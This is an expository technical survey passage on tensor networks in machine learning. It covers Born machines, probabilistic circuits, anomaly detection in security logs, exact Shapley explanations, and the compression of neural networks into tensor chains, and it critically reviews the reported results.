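Han and colleagues trained Born machines on black-and-white images, using the same sweeps over pairs of tensors as Stoudenmire and Schwab's classifier. The loss is the average of −ln P over the images. If it falls by 1, the images become e ≈ 2.7 times as probable on average.

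Their simplest data set contains the 30 images of 4×4 pixels that consist only of full vertical bars or only of full horizontal stripes. The chain's loss came within 10⁻¹⁰ of the best possible value, ln 30, and all of the million samples drawn from the trained chain were among these 30 images. The trained chain's bond dimensions also matched the known minimum for representing this distribution exactly.

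Handwritten digits were much harder to model. Han and colleagues trained a chain with bond dimensions of up to 800 on 1,000 MNIST images at the full 28×28 pixels. Its loss on these images fell to 16.8, compared with 6.9 for a model that memorised them perfectly. Its samples had blank margins and recognisable pen strokes, but many did not look like any digit. Stoudenmire and Schwab's classifier needed a bond dimension of only 120. Han and colleagues suggest that local features are enough to recognise a digit, whereas drawing one requires correlations between distant pixels.

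The chain ran through the image row by row, and its bond dimensions were large in the middle of the image, where the digits vary most. They were also large at the left and right edges, where the pixels are always blank, because all correlations between one row and the next have to pass through these bonds. A large bond dimension at the edges therefore does not mean that the pixels there are important.

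The exact conditional probabilities were useful for repairing images. When Han and colleagues removed 12 columns from a training image, the chain restored it almost perfectly. When they removed 12 rows, the results were plausible but less faithful, and one digit changed from a 1 to a 7. The chain could also complete images from outside the training set.

Overfitting depended strongly on the amount of training data. On digits shrunk to 14×14 pixels, the test loss of a chain trained on 1,000 images fell to 40.3 and then rose quickly. With 10,000 images the lowest test loss was 33.7, and with 60,000 the loss was still falling when training stopped. A chain can store arbitrary patterns without error, up to a number equal to its bond dimension, which is a concern if the training data are private.

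*Tensor networks for unsupervised machine learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares tensor networks with neural models on the same black-and-white version of MNIST, with 50,000 training images. The neural models date from 2016 or earlier.

| Model | Kind | Test loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | Born machine | 101.5 |
| Tree | Born machine | 94.3 |
| NADE | autoregressive neural network | 88.3 |
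| MADE | autoregressive neural network | 86.6 |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | neural network | 86.3 (approximate) |
| One chain per pixel | autoregressive tensor network | 84.1 |
| One chain per pixel, with convolutions | hybrid | 81.8 |
| PixelCNN | convolutional autoregressive network | 81.3 |

A difference of 20 in natural log-likelihood between the plain chain and PixelCNN means that PixelCNN gave a typical test image a probability several hundred million times as high. PixelCNN also used only about 21,000 parameters, compared with up to 15.7 million.

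Liu, Li and colleagues tried to close this gap with the autoregressive tensor network. A separate chain predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and an exponential function turns the chain's output into a probability. The model still gives exact probabilities and samples, and it does better than the two older autoregressive networks without convolutions. But sums over earlier pixels cannot be moved through the exponentials, so the model can no longer efficiently compute marginals over arbitrary sets of pixels, which is the ability that distinguished the plain chain from neural models. Most of the improvement over the plain chain depends on giving up this ability.

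### Probabilistic circuits

Computer scientists developed a closely related family of models, called probabilistic circuits, largely independently of the physics literature. *SymCircuit* (2026) defines a circuit as a set of simple distributions over single variables, combined by weighted sums and products. A product may combine only parts with no variables in common, and a sum may combine only parts with the same variables. These conditions allow sums over a variable to be moved down to where that variable enters the circuit, as in a chain. Computing any marginal therefore takes a number of steps proportional to the number of connections in the circuit.

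A tree tensor network with non-negative entries is a circuit of this kind, in which each bond value labels one of the weighted sums. Some circuits split their variables according to a fixed tree. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) describes these as hierarchical tensor factorizations, following work by Loconte and colleagues on how circuits and tensor factorizations are related. *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) examines the choice between non-negative entries and squaring, which also exists for circuits.

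Peharz lists marginals, conditionals, expectations and most probable explanations among the things that circuits can compute exactly. Computing most probable explanations normally requires a further restriction called determinism, which means that at most one term of each sum is nonzero for any complete input.

Researchers have scaled circuits up to colour photographs, but the restrictions still limit them. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (2026) observes that enlarging circuits often brings diminishing returns, and that adding dependencies can make exact inference infeasible unless they fit the way the circuit splits its variables. *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) tests a circuit on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet32, a set of photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels. It divides each image into four quadrants and adds up their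 log-probabilities, ignoring any dependence between quadrants. It compares the circuit with other circuits, so the results do not show how close these models are to neural ones.

### Finding attacks in system logs

Anomaly detection needs only a probability for each event. One trains a model on normal events and raises an alarm when the model gives a new event a very low probability. Aizpurua, Palmer and Orús (2024), in *Tensor Networks for Explainable Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, use a Born machine for this and present it as a more transparent alternative to neural networks. All three work for Multiverse Computing, a company that sells software based on tensor networks, and the cybersecurity company CounterCraft supplied the data.

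The data are five days of logs containing 674,704 events, of which 1,007 belong to reported attacks. Each event has 23 features, such as the program that started a process, the user and the type of event. Aizpurua and colleagues trained the chain on the earliest 70% of the harmless events, with a bond dimension of around 120, and tested it on the remaining harmless events and all the attacks.

On average, the chain flagged 83.5% of the attack events and 1.39% of the harmless ones, and it detected every type of attack at least once. Aizpurua and colleagues also report a precision of 92.3%, which is hard to reconcile with these figures if precision has its usual meaning, the share of alarms that are real attacks. If the five days are pooled, the chain raised about 2,800 false alarms (1.39% of roughly 202,000 harmless test events) and about 840 correct ones (83.5% of the attacks), which gives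 a precision of about 23%. The features include tags for known attack techniques, which may have made detection easier.

They conclude that the chain rivals autoencoders and GANs. (An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly.) Their comparison plots false positive rates but omits the share of attacks that each competitor detected. Any detector can reduce its false alarms by raising its threshold, so these rates alone do not show which model is better.

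Hohenfeld, Beuerle and Mounzer (2025), in *Explaining Anomalies with Tensor Networks*, give a fuller comparison on three public data sets (heartbeats, satellite images and emails). They extend the method to real-valued features with orthonormal polynomials, which keep the integrals for marginals as simple as sums over bits. The scores below are the probability that the model ranks a random anomaly in held-out data as more anomalous than a random normal case. Guessing would score 0.5.

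| Model | Heartbeats | Satellite images | Emails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Tree | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Autoencoder | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Isolation forest | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Support vector machine | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The tensor networks do about as well as a small autoencoder. The isolation forest, a much simpler method that measures how quickly random splits of the data separate a point from the rest, is the best model for emails and, by a small margin, for satellite images. The tensor networks have 1.5 to 2.5 times as many parameters as the autoencoder, and Hohenfeld and colleagues warn that training could require too much computation for data with many features.

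### Probabilities and entropies as explanations

The simplest explanation Aizpurua and colleagues offer is the probability of each feature's value, so an analyst who receives an alarm can look up which values were improbable. The path of the program that started a process had an average probability of 0.87 in harmless events and 0.03 in attacks. For the user name, the averages were 0.55 and 0.02.

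The chain can also compute conditional probabilities. Fixing one feature at a particular value raised the probability of another feature's most common value from 0.54 to 0.78. These probabilities come directly from the trained tensors, whereas an autoencoder would need an additional method to estimate them.

Aizpurua and colleagues write the probability of a whole event as the product of the probabilities of its separate features. This is correct only if the features are independent, and the bonds are there to represent dependence. In the Born machine f²/6, the input (0,1,0) has probability zero, but the product of its three marginals is ⅙ × 1 × ⅙ = 1/36. An explanation based on separate features would miss an attack that combines ordinary values in an unusual way. Multiplying conditional probabilities, each given the features already considered, would avoid the error.

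The entropy of a feature is supposed to measure how strongly it depends on the others. Aizpurua and colleagues trained the chain only on harmless events, so its entropies describe normal activity. This weakens their suggestion that high entropy often indicates complex dependencies such as coordinated attacks. Felser and colleagues successfully discarded low-entropy inputs from their jet classifier, but their tensor contained the class labels. Applying the same rule to this chain would discard the program path, which had one of the lowest entropies even though it distinguished attacks best in the examples above.

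The entanglement entropy of a Born machine can also be high when the variables are statistically independent. Suppose the output for two bits is ½, except for (1,1), where it is −½. Squaring gives every combination a probability of ¼, so the bits are independent. But the matrix of outputs has two equal singular values, so the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. Han and colleagues point out that such signs don't affect the probabilities but may increase the entanglement and the bond dimension. Putting the network in canonical form removes the gauge freedom but doesn't determine the signs.

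The same problem affects mutual information, which measures how much one feature reveals about another. Aizpurua and colleagues compute it by adding the entropies of the two features and subtracting the entropy of the pair. With quantum entropies, this formula gives 2 bits for the two independent bits above, although the correct value is zero. Computing ordinary mutual information from the exact marginals of the pair, which the chain also provides, avoids this error.

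Hohenfeld and colleagues partially checked such explanations. They trained a chain and a tree on satellite data in which 5% of the cases were anomalies, then compared the models' mutual information with separate estimates from the data. The models' pattern of mutual information resembled that of the normal cases, which was not visible in the contaminated training data. In one abnormal heartbeat, the improbable section also matched a known type of arrhythmia, with a sharp rise and reversal at the end of the beat. Both comparisons were visual, and the heartbeat is a single example.

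Aizpurua and colleagues claim an "unprecedented level of transparency", but they measured only properties of the model. They did not test whether the flagged features were the real signs of an attack, or whether analysts made better decisions with these explanations than with those available for an autoencoder.

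## Computing Shapley explanations exactly

People affected by a prediction often want to know how much each feature of their case contributed to it. Shapley values measure this by dividing a single prediction among its input features. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. One can compute these values exactly for tensor chains, but usually has to estimate them for neural networks.

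### Revealing features one at a time

Suppose that all the features of an input start hidden and are revealed one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders. In the common version that Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) study in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, revealed features keep their actual values and hidden ones take random values from a data distribution. Practitioners call the method SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations.

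Take the model g = 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂ and the input (1,1), for which the prediction is 6. If hidden features are fair coin flips, the expected predictions are:

| Revealed features | Expected prediction |
| --- | --- |
| none | 2 |
| x₁ | 4 |
| x₂ | 3 |
| both | 6 |

Revealing x₁ first raises the expected prediction by 2, and revealing x₂ then adds another 2. In the other order, x₂ adds 1 and x₁ adds 3. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 2.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂. They add up to 4, the difference between the prediction and the overall average.

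With n features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

where S runs over all sets of features without i, and V(S) is the expected prediction when S is revealed. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. As Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, no other way of dividing the total satisfies three conditions at once. Features that always make the same difference get equal shares, a feature that never makes a difference gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the separate shares.

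### Why neural networks need estimates

Computing Shapley values directly requires an average over the data for every subset of features, and thirty features have more than a billion subsets. No shortcut is likely to work for every model. Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the overall average, so computing them all also gives that average. For a small ReLU network that checks a list of constraints, averaging the output over uniformly random binary inputs amounts to counting the inputs that satisfy every constraint, which has no known efficient method. Marzouk and colleagues cite proofs that computing Shapley values is intractable even for a single neuron with a sigmoid activation and binary inputs.

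Practitioners therefore use estimates. KernelSHAP, for example, evaluates the model on a sample of feature subsets and fits the Shapley values by weighted regression. Some simpler models have exact methods, such as TreeSHAP for decision trees.

### One contraction for all subsets

Marzouk and colleagues turn the whole sum into one tensor network with four components. Two are the model and the data distribution, each written as a tensor network. The third is a set of small "router" tensors, one per feature. Each has a two-way switch that passes the model either the feature's actual value or a value from the data distribution. Fixing all the switches and summing over the data gives V(S) for one set S.

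The fourth component holds the Shapley weights, which are positive for sets that include the explained feature and negative for the others. For x₁ in the example, the weighted sum is (6 + 4 − 3 − 2)/2 = 2.5. Summing over the switches adds up all 2ⁿ terms. The weights fit into a chain because they depend only on how many features are revealed and whether the explained feature is among them. The chain carries a running count and the index of the explained feature, so a bond dimension of n² is enough.

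This construction works for a tensor network of any shape, but it isn't always efficient. Marzouk and colleagues prove that the general problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They write each constraint in the formula as a chain that tracks whether any variable has satisfied it yet, and use copy tensors to connect each variable to all the chains. The result is a grid, whose loops make it hard to contract exactly.

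If the model and the distribution are both chains with the same variable order, merging the four tensors at each position gives a single chain. Its bond dimension is at most n²·χ_M·χ_P, where χ_M and χ_P are the bond dimensions of the model and the distribution. The computation therefore grows polynomially.

The work also divides well among parallel processors. Multiplying neighbouring matrices in pairs handles a thousand features in ten rounds. Each matrix multiplication can itself run in parallel, so the total time is poly-logarithmic, growing as log n·(log n + log χ_M + log χ_P). But this bound assumes about n⁵·χ_M·χ_P processors, or 10¹² for 100 features when both bond dimensions are 10. No existing computer has that many, so the theorem gives little indication of actual run times.

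The inputs must be discrete, and the data distribution must itself be a chain. Independent features, hidden Markov models and Born machines all meet the second condition. The empirical distribution, which weights every example in a data set equally, does too, but its bond dimension can be as large as the number of examples.

### Decision trees, recurrent networks and binarized networks

Some other models can be rewritten as chains. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features and ends at a leaf that holds the prediction. The equivalent chain carries one number per leaf, which stays at 1 while the features read so far fit the path to that leaf and otherwise becomes 0, so its bond dimension is the number of leaves. The Shapley values of an ensemble of trees are the sum of the individual trees' Shapley values, weighted as in the ensemble. A recurrent network without activation functions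 is a chain that repeats the same tensor at every step, with a bond dimension one larger than the length of its hidden vector.

Polynomial-time methods for these models already existed. Marzouk and colleagues add the parallel bound and allow more general data distributions.

Computing exact Shapley values for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, is intractable even when their depth is limited. With one hidden layer, each hidden neuron can check one constraint of a logical formula and the output neuron can check that all the constraints hold, so computing the Shapley values again requires counting the formula's solutions.

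Limiting the width does help. A binarized neuron fires if at least R of its inputs match its weights, and a chain can count the matches up to R. To count matches for W neurons at once, the chain needs one bond value for each combination of their counts, or (R + 1)^W values. The later layers depend only on which of the W neurons in the first layer fired, so a table with 2^W entries can replace all the later layers, however many there are.

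With R = 50, three neurons need about 133,000 bond values, but a hundred neurons need more than 10¹⁷⁰. The result therefore makes exact explanations feasible only for very narrow networks. For a fixed width, the cost is polynomial in the number of inputs, but the exponent can rise with the width because R may be as large as the number of inputs. If R is also limited, the exponent no longer depends on the width.

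### Measured run times

Marzouk and colleagues report no experiments. The available run times come from *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025), which introduces a different approach. The method fits a tensor network to a neural network's behaviour near one input, then computes exact Shapley values for the fitted model.

Their method replaces the sum over subsets with a polynomial. It treats each feature as if it were revealed at a random time between 0 and 1. When x₁ appears at time t, each other feature is already visible with probability t. In the example, x₁ adds 2 if x₂ is hidden and 3 if it is visible, so its expected effect is 2 + t, which averages 2.5 over all times. With n features, the expected effect is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1, so its values at n different times determine it. Each value requires only two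 evaluations of the tensor network.

Heidari and colleagues first tested the method on artificial functions that suit it. After fitting, each explanation took 3.5 milliseconds for 10 features and 19.7 for 50, compared with 18.7 and 447.3 for KernelSHAP-IQ, a sampling method that also estimates interactions between features. They then explained a neural network trained on diabetes data and compared the results with exact values from enumerating all subsets of features. The scores below are cosine similarities, where 1 means the values have exactly the right proportions.

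| Method | Time for single features | Single features | Pairs | Triples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted tensor network | 2.8 ms (68.2 ms with fitting) | 0.994 | 0.637 | 0.143 |
| KernelSHAP-IQ, 100 model evaluations | 87.5 ms | 0.990 | 0.498 | 0.085 |
| KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 model evaluations | 635 ms | 0.980 | 0.633 | 0.175 |

Without counting fitting time, the tensor network is about 31 times as fast as the quicker sampling run. With fitting included, it is only 1.3 times as fast, and even that figure spreads the fitting time over a group of neighbouring cases. Both methods are much less accurate for pairs and triples of features, whose values measure how the features act together.

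The Shapley values are exact for the fitted model but may only approximate the neural network's. If the fitted model's V(S) is within ε of the neural network's for every set S, each Shapley value is within 2ε of the neural network's. In practice, one can check only a sample of sets, which doesn't bound the largest error.

*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) extends the method to neural networks that classify molecules, using tensor networks connected in the same way as the molecule's atoms. For small molecules, the results had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact values. These tensor networks were also more accurate than chain-shaped ones with the same number of parameters, whose accuracy depended on the order of the atoms. But a single explanation of a molecule took 198 seconds, including training, while GraphSHAP-IQ, a method designed for this kind of neural network, took 12.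 For most molecules, the tensor network was faster only after 50 queries about the same molecule. A training setup that needed less computation reduced that number to about five.

### The choice of background data

Exact computation removes sampling error but leaves open which data distribution to use. Changing it changes the explanation, even if the model and the prediction stay the same. For g at the input (1,1):

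| Hidden features | Value of x₁ | Value of x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| both fair coin flips | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ a fair coin flip, x₂ equal to 1 in 90% of cases | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| both always 0 | 4 | 2 |

All three rows are exact. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that versions of the Shapley value give such different results that the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning. The theorem singles out one way of dividing the total only after someone has chosen V.

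Kumar and colleagues describe a dilemma in this choice. The version that Marzouk and colleagues compute draws the hidden features independently of the revealed ones, which can create impossible inputs. If a data set contains x₁, x₂ and their product x₃, hiding only x₃ usually produces an input where x₃ is not the product. The explanation then depends on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack by Slack and colleagues, who exploited this by building models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanations look fair.

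The alternative is to draw the hidden features conditionally on the revealed ones. This avoids impossible inputs, but a feature that the model ignores can receive credit if it is correlated with one that the model uses. It also requires a conditional distribution for every subset. A chain can provide these, but each conditional average is a quotient with its own denominator, so the sum over subsets is no longer a single contraction like the one Marzouk and colleagues use.

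Shapley values also describe only one prediction. If hidden features are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the function f = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ has Shapley values ⅜, ¾ and ⅜ at (1,1,1). The function ¾x₁ + 1½x₂ + ¾x₃ − 1 has the same Shapley values and prediction there, and the same overall average. Yet setting x₂ to 0 reduces f to 0 and the other function to ½. The Shapley values don't show that f is 0 whenever x₂ is 0, regardless of x₁ and x₃.

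### Can an exact value mislead?

Huang and Marques-Silva argue in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that even exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly. They compare the values with a logical test, which finds the minimal sets of features that guarantee the prediction. A feature in none of these sets is irrelevant.

A model with two binary features shows the conflict. It outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1, and otherwise outputs 0 if x₂ = 1 and 4 if x₂ = 0. At the input (1,1), x₁ alone guarantees the prediction of 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. But if the features are independent fair coin flips, x₁ has a Shapley value of 0 and x₂ has a value of −½. Revealing x₁ lowers the expected prediction by ½ if it comes first and raises it by ½ if it comes second, so the two effects cancel.

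One could object that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. The value of −½ is a correct average, because learning that x₂ = 1 while x₁ is hidden does lower the expected prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers this objection by arguing that the conflict is too severe for the values to serve as measures of importance. A feature can get the largest value even though it plays no part in guaranteeing the prediction or in finding a small change that would alter it. This answer is convincing if users take the values to show what determined a prediction, but less so if they want only average effects.

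*The Explanation Game* (2025) rejects the existing SHAP scores where rigour is essential, but keeps Shapley's rule and changes the quantity that it divides. For example, V(S) could be 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the model above, x₁ would then get 1 and x₂ would get 0. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) shows that scores can still mislead when a fixed baseline replaces the distribution.

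The efficient algorithm for chains does not carry over directly to this revised definition, because it relies on V(S) being an average that it can sum with the averages for all other subsets. Under the revised definition, V(S) records only whether the features in S guarantee a prediction. Marzouk and colleagues leave alternative definitions of V to future work and do not defend the axioms behind SHAP.

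## Compressing neural networks into tensor form

Instead of training a tensor network from scratch, one can convert a trained neural network into one. Most methods do this mainly to save memory, converting one weight matrix at a time and keeping the activation functions. A few replace the whole network, including its activation functions, with a single chain of tensors. Researchers call both approaches tensorizing, but the exact methods for chains apply only to the second.

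### From a weight matrix to a chain

Take a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs. Its weight matrix W has 1,048,576 entries. Since 1,024 = 4⁵, five base-4 digits identify a row of W and another five identify a column, much as digit encoding does for real numbers. This turns W into a tensor with ten indices of size 4. The usual format pairs the first row digit with the first column digit, the second with the second, and so on, and gives each pair its own small tensor:

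W(i₁…i₅, j₁…j₅) = A₁(i₁, j₁) · A₂(i₂, j₂) · A₃(i₃, j₃) · A₄(i₄, j₄) · A₅(i₅, j₅)

For any choice of digits, A₁ is a row vector, A₅ is a column vector and the other three are matrices. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (Hamreras, Singh and Orús, 2025) describes how to compute the tensors from left to right. The first step is to arrange W as a matrix with 16 rows, one for each value of the first pair, and take its singular value decomposition. The left factor becomes A₁. Repeating this on the remainder gives A₂, and so on.

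With a bond dimension of 16, A₁ and A₅ have 4 × 4 × 16 = 256 entries each, and the three middle tensors have 16 × 4 × 4 × 16 = 4,096 each. The chain therefore has 12,800 numbers, 82 times fewer than W. An exact chain for an arbitrary W would need bond dimensions of 16, 256, 256 and 16, with 1,180,160 numbers in total, more than W has. The saving comes entirely from truncating the two middle bonds from 256 to 16. The dropped singular values bound the error in W but not the loss of accuracy in the network's predictions.

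Hamreras and colleagues point out that these bond dimensions are not directly related to the ordinary rank of W. The identity matrix has rank 1,024, yet a chain can represent it with bonds of dimension 1 and 80 numbers. A matrix with entries uᵢvⱼ has rank 1, but if u and v are random vectors, the two middle bonds of its chain must have the full dimension of 256.

Tensorizing thus restricts W differently from the more common low-rank factorization, which writes W as a product of two thin matrices. With 12,800 numbers, that product can only reach rank 6. Tarasov and colleagues cite a theorem that almost every chain of this kind, however small its bonds, gives a matrix of full rank. Full rank does not guarantee a good approximation, though, and they also cite findings that chains with small bonds tend to lose some of the layer's expressive power.

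### Parameters saved and accuracy lost

The approach goes back to *Tensorizing Neural Networks* (2015), in which Novikov, Podoprikhin and colleagues replaced fully connected layers with chains of tensors. In VGG networks, they shrank one layer's weight matrix by a factor of up to 200,000, but the whole network by a factor of at most 7, because the other layers still had many weights.

Compression ratios for language models can mislead in the same way. Tarasov and colleagues use the 8-billion-parameter model LLaMA-3-8B as an example. One of its feed-forward matrices has 58.7 million entries, and a chain of bond dimension 64 in its place would have about 1 million. The embedding table stores a vector for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and chains of bond dimension 4 can make it 12.8 times smaller. But the table holds only 6.5% of the model's parameters, so this shrinks the whole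 model by 6%. These figures count parameters and do not measure how well the smaller model works.

Evidence on accuracy is thinner. In their survey, Tarasov and colleagues describe how Chekalina and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, with chains in place of its dense layers. When the bonds were large enough, its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose only slightly. The survey compares several methods for training tensorized language models from scratch, but only one other reports perplexity on a language-modelling benchmark. Its baseline has a different depth and width from the tensorized model, so part of the saving may come from that difference. Three further methods have no language-modelling results.

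The best-known commercial method is CompactifAI, from Multiverse Computing. Tomut and colleagues (2024) combined it with quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. They report that this cut the memory of LLaMA-2 7B by 93% and its parameters by 70%, made inference 25% faster and lowered accuracy by 2 to 3%. Removing 70% of the parameters leaves 30% of the memory, a reduction by a factor of about 3.3. The further drop from 30% to 7%, a factor of more than four, must come from quantization, so quantization reduced memory by a larger factor than the tensor networks did.

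Hamreras and colleagues, who all list Multiverse Computing as an affiliation, present tensorization as a complement to quantization and to pruning, which removes weights or units. They write that combined methods often do better than single ones, but two of the three works they cite for this combine quantization or pruning with distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) and do not use tensor networks. They argue for a research direction and report no new experiments, so their article does not show whether a chain preserves more accuracy than a quantized or pruned model of the same size.

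Trained weights may lack the low-rank structure that a tensor chain requires, in which case compressing them fails. Training a tensorized network from the start might avoid this, but researchers have explored it little. They must also choose the shape of the network, the number of tensors and the bond dimensions, usually by rules of thumb. Combining tensorization with quantization is difficult too, because most quantization methods are designed for dense weights, and weights that are already quantized leave a chain less freedom.

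### Why a smaller layer can be slower

Multiplying a vector by the dense matrix W takes 1,048,576 multiplications. Applying the five small tensors one after another takes 3,276,800, about three times as many, although the chain has 82 times fewer parameters. Merging the first two tensors and the last two in advance reduces the count to about 1.6 million, which is still more than for W.

*Tensorization of Neural Networks for Improved Privacy and Interpretability* (Pareja Monturiol, Pozas-Kerstjens and Pérez-García, 2025) gives a similar example for a 768 × 3,072 matrix from the language model BERT. A chain with a bond dimension of 10 has 3,850 parameters instead of 2.4 million, but needs 19% more operations.

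Activation functions are one reason a tensorized network may not run faster than the original. A ReLU acts on each entry of the full output vector, so the computation has to return to a dense vector after every layer. Graphics processors are also optimised for large matrix multiplications, and Tarasov and colleagues note that a tensorized model can run more slowly than the original even when it needs fewer operations. A real speed-up requires specially written low-level code.

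### Bond indices as internal features

Hamreras and colleagues also argue that tensorized layers could be easier to interpret. A chain of small tensors is equivalent to a stack of sparse linear layers, one per tensor. Its bonds are internal spaces that carry information from each layer to the next, and a dense matrix has none. Hamreras and colleagues expect the bonds to develop features relevant to the task, so researchers could follow step by step how a tensorized layer builds its output.

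Researchers have also proposed replacing the dense layers of sparse autoencoders with chains of tensors. Interpretability researchers use these autoencoders to rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The replacement might show how an autoencoder separates features that share a neuron. Another proposal is to use entropies at the bonds between tensors to measure how correlations are organised in weights, activations or data.

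The worked example shows that bonds can be difficult to interpret. Midway through the calculation, a bond of dimension 16 gives 16 values for each of 1,024 combinations of the remaining digits. That makes 16,384 numbers, sixteen times as many as in the layer's input or output, so the bond can't be read as 16 features of the input.

The bonds also depend on how the neurons are numbered. Renumbering the hidden neurons of an ordinary network, along with their connections, doesn't change what it computes, but it changes the digits and therefore the chain. For instance, if W is the identity matrix, shuffling its rows raises the middle bond dimensions from 1 to around 250. The canonical form removes gauge freedom for a given numbering, but it doesn't determine which numbering to use.

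This problem is smaller when the indices already have a meaning. Tarasov and colleagues describe a method, LeSTD, that stacks a language model's attention matrices by head (a unit that gathers information from earlier tokens) and by type (query, key, value and output), then finds factors that all heads share. For LLaMA-3-8B, they calculate that such a scheme would store one layer's attention weights in 6.6 million numbers instead of 42 million. Someone inspecting the result could at least tell which head a number belongs to, although this format still has gauge freedom.

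Tensorizing single layers adds little transparency if the activations stay the same, even when the indices are meaningful. Each weight matrix is a linear map, and an ordinary singular value decomposition already splits it into canonical parts that do not depend on how the neurons are numbered. Most of the difficulty of understanding a network comes from the activations between these maps. Tensor chains inside the layers do not change the ReLUs between them, so averages over all inputs are no easier to compute. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues conclude that tensorizing layer by layer does not solve the original network's interpretability problems. Networks that multiply signals instead of applying activations do not have this problem, and one can truncate a whole stack of layers in them at once.

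Hamreras and colleagues would like to remove it for other networks too, by keeping the activations in tensor form and applying nonlinear functions directly to the small tensors. They warn that a ReLU used this way could discard useful negative entries. The result would also depend on the gauge, because equivalent sets of small tensors have different negative entries, so the network's definition would have to specify a gauge.

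### Rebuilding a whole network from its answers

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues instead turn an entire trained network into one MPS. They need only the network's outputs for inputs they choose (black-box access), not its weights.

Their algorithm relies on the fact that a few rows and columns of a low-rank matrix determine all the others. If f(x, y) is a single product g(x)·h(y), one row and one column are enough:

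f(x, y) = f(x, y₀) · f(x₀, y) / f(x₀, y₀)

where x₀ and y₀ are any values for which f is not zero. A function of rank r needs r rows and r columns.

To apply this to many variables, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues choose N example inputs, called pivots, usually from the training data or a similar source. To find the tensor for the k-th variable, they take the first k − 1 values from one pivot and the values after position k from another, and try several values for the k-th variable. They query the network on every combination and arrange the outputs in a table. A singular value decomposition keeps the most important directions in the table, and a least-squares calculation then gives the tensor. One pass along the variables completes the chain. With 100 pivots, 500 variables and two features per variable, this takes on the order of 10 million queries, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰⁰ entries of the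 full weight tensor.

When the function was a random chain with a bond dimension of 10 and up to 200 variables, 35 pivots typically recovered it to about fourteen decimal places. Neural networks were harder to recover, and the table shows the results for them with 100 pivots and bond dimensions of at most 10 for images and 5 for voices. The first two tasks are to distinguish vertical bars from horizontal stripes, and the last is to classify speakers as women or men from one second of audio. For the images, the chain's accuracy is estimated from how often it agreed with the network.

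| Task | Neural network | Chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bars and stripes, 12×12 pixels | 100% | about 99.5% |
| Bars and stripes, 20×20 pixels | 100% | about 85% |
| MNIST digits, 12×12 pixels | 98% | about 79% |
| Voices | about 82% | 70–75%, or 78–80% after retraining |

The choice of pivots matters a lot. An older method that searches for its own pivots disagreed with the network on 84% of the digits. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues think a chain is poorly suited to the two-dimensional patterns the network probably learned. They add that gradient training can bring a chain close to the original 98%, but this produces a different model.

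The rebuilt chain may be a different model from the neural network, which is a problem for interpretation. On the digits, the chain usually chose the same class as the network, but its errors in the output values were more than five times as large as the values themselves, measured by root mean square. On the smallest bars and stripes, the error was still about 40%, although the two models almost always agreed. Even an exact analysis of the chain could therefore give a wrong account of how the neural network reaches its decisions.

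The chain is also not necessarily smaller than the neural network. For the voices, a chain with bonds of dimension 5 has about 25,000 numbers, and so does the network, which has a single hidden layer of 50 neurons.

### A known quantum state as the test of interpretation

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues demonstrated interpretability on a problem from physics. The AKLT state describes a row of quantum spins and can be written exactly as a chain of tensors with a bond dimension of 2. No measurement on a single spin can detect its phase of matter, but the phase can be identified from how the state's symmetries act on the bonds. There, applying two of the symmetry operations in opposite orders gives results with opposite signs.

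The algorithm could query the value of the state for any configuration of spins. With 12 pivots, it recovered the state exactly, even for 500 spins. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues then used the chain to compute a number that is +1 in the ordinary phase and −1 in the unusual one. They obtained −1 with as few as 6 pivots, which were too few to recover the state exactly.

This number is a good example of a canonical property because it stays the same under the gauge freedom that remains after the tensors are put in canonical form. It also answers a question physicists already cared about. But the queried function was the known chain, used in place of a neural network, so the experiment did not uncover anything a neural network had learned. The experiment also depended on an existing theory of what the bonds mean, and no comparable theory exists for the bonds of a voice classifier.

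### How weights leak information about training data

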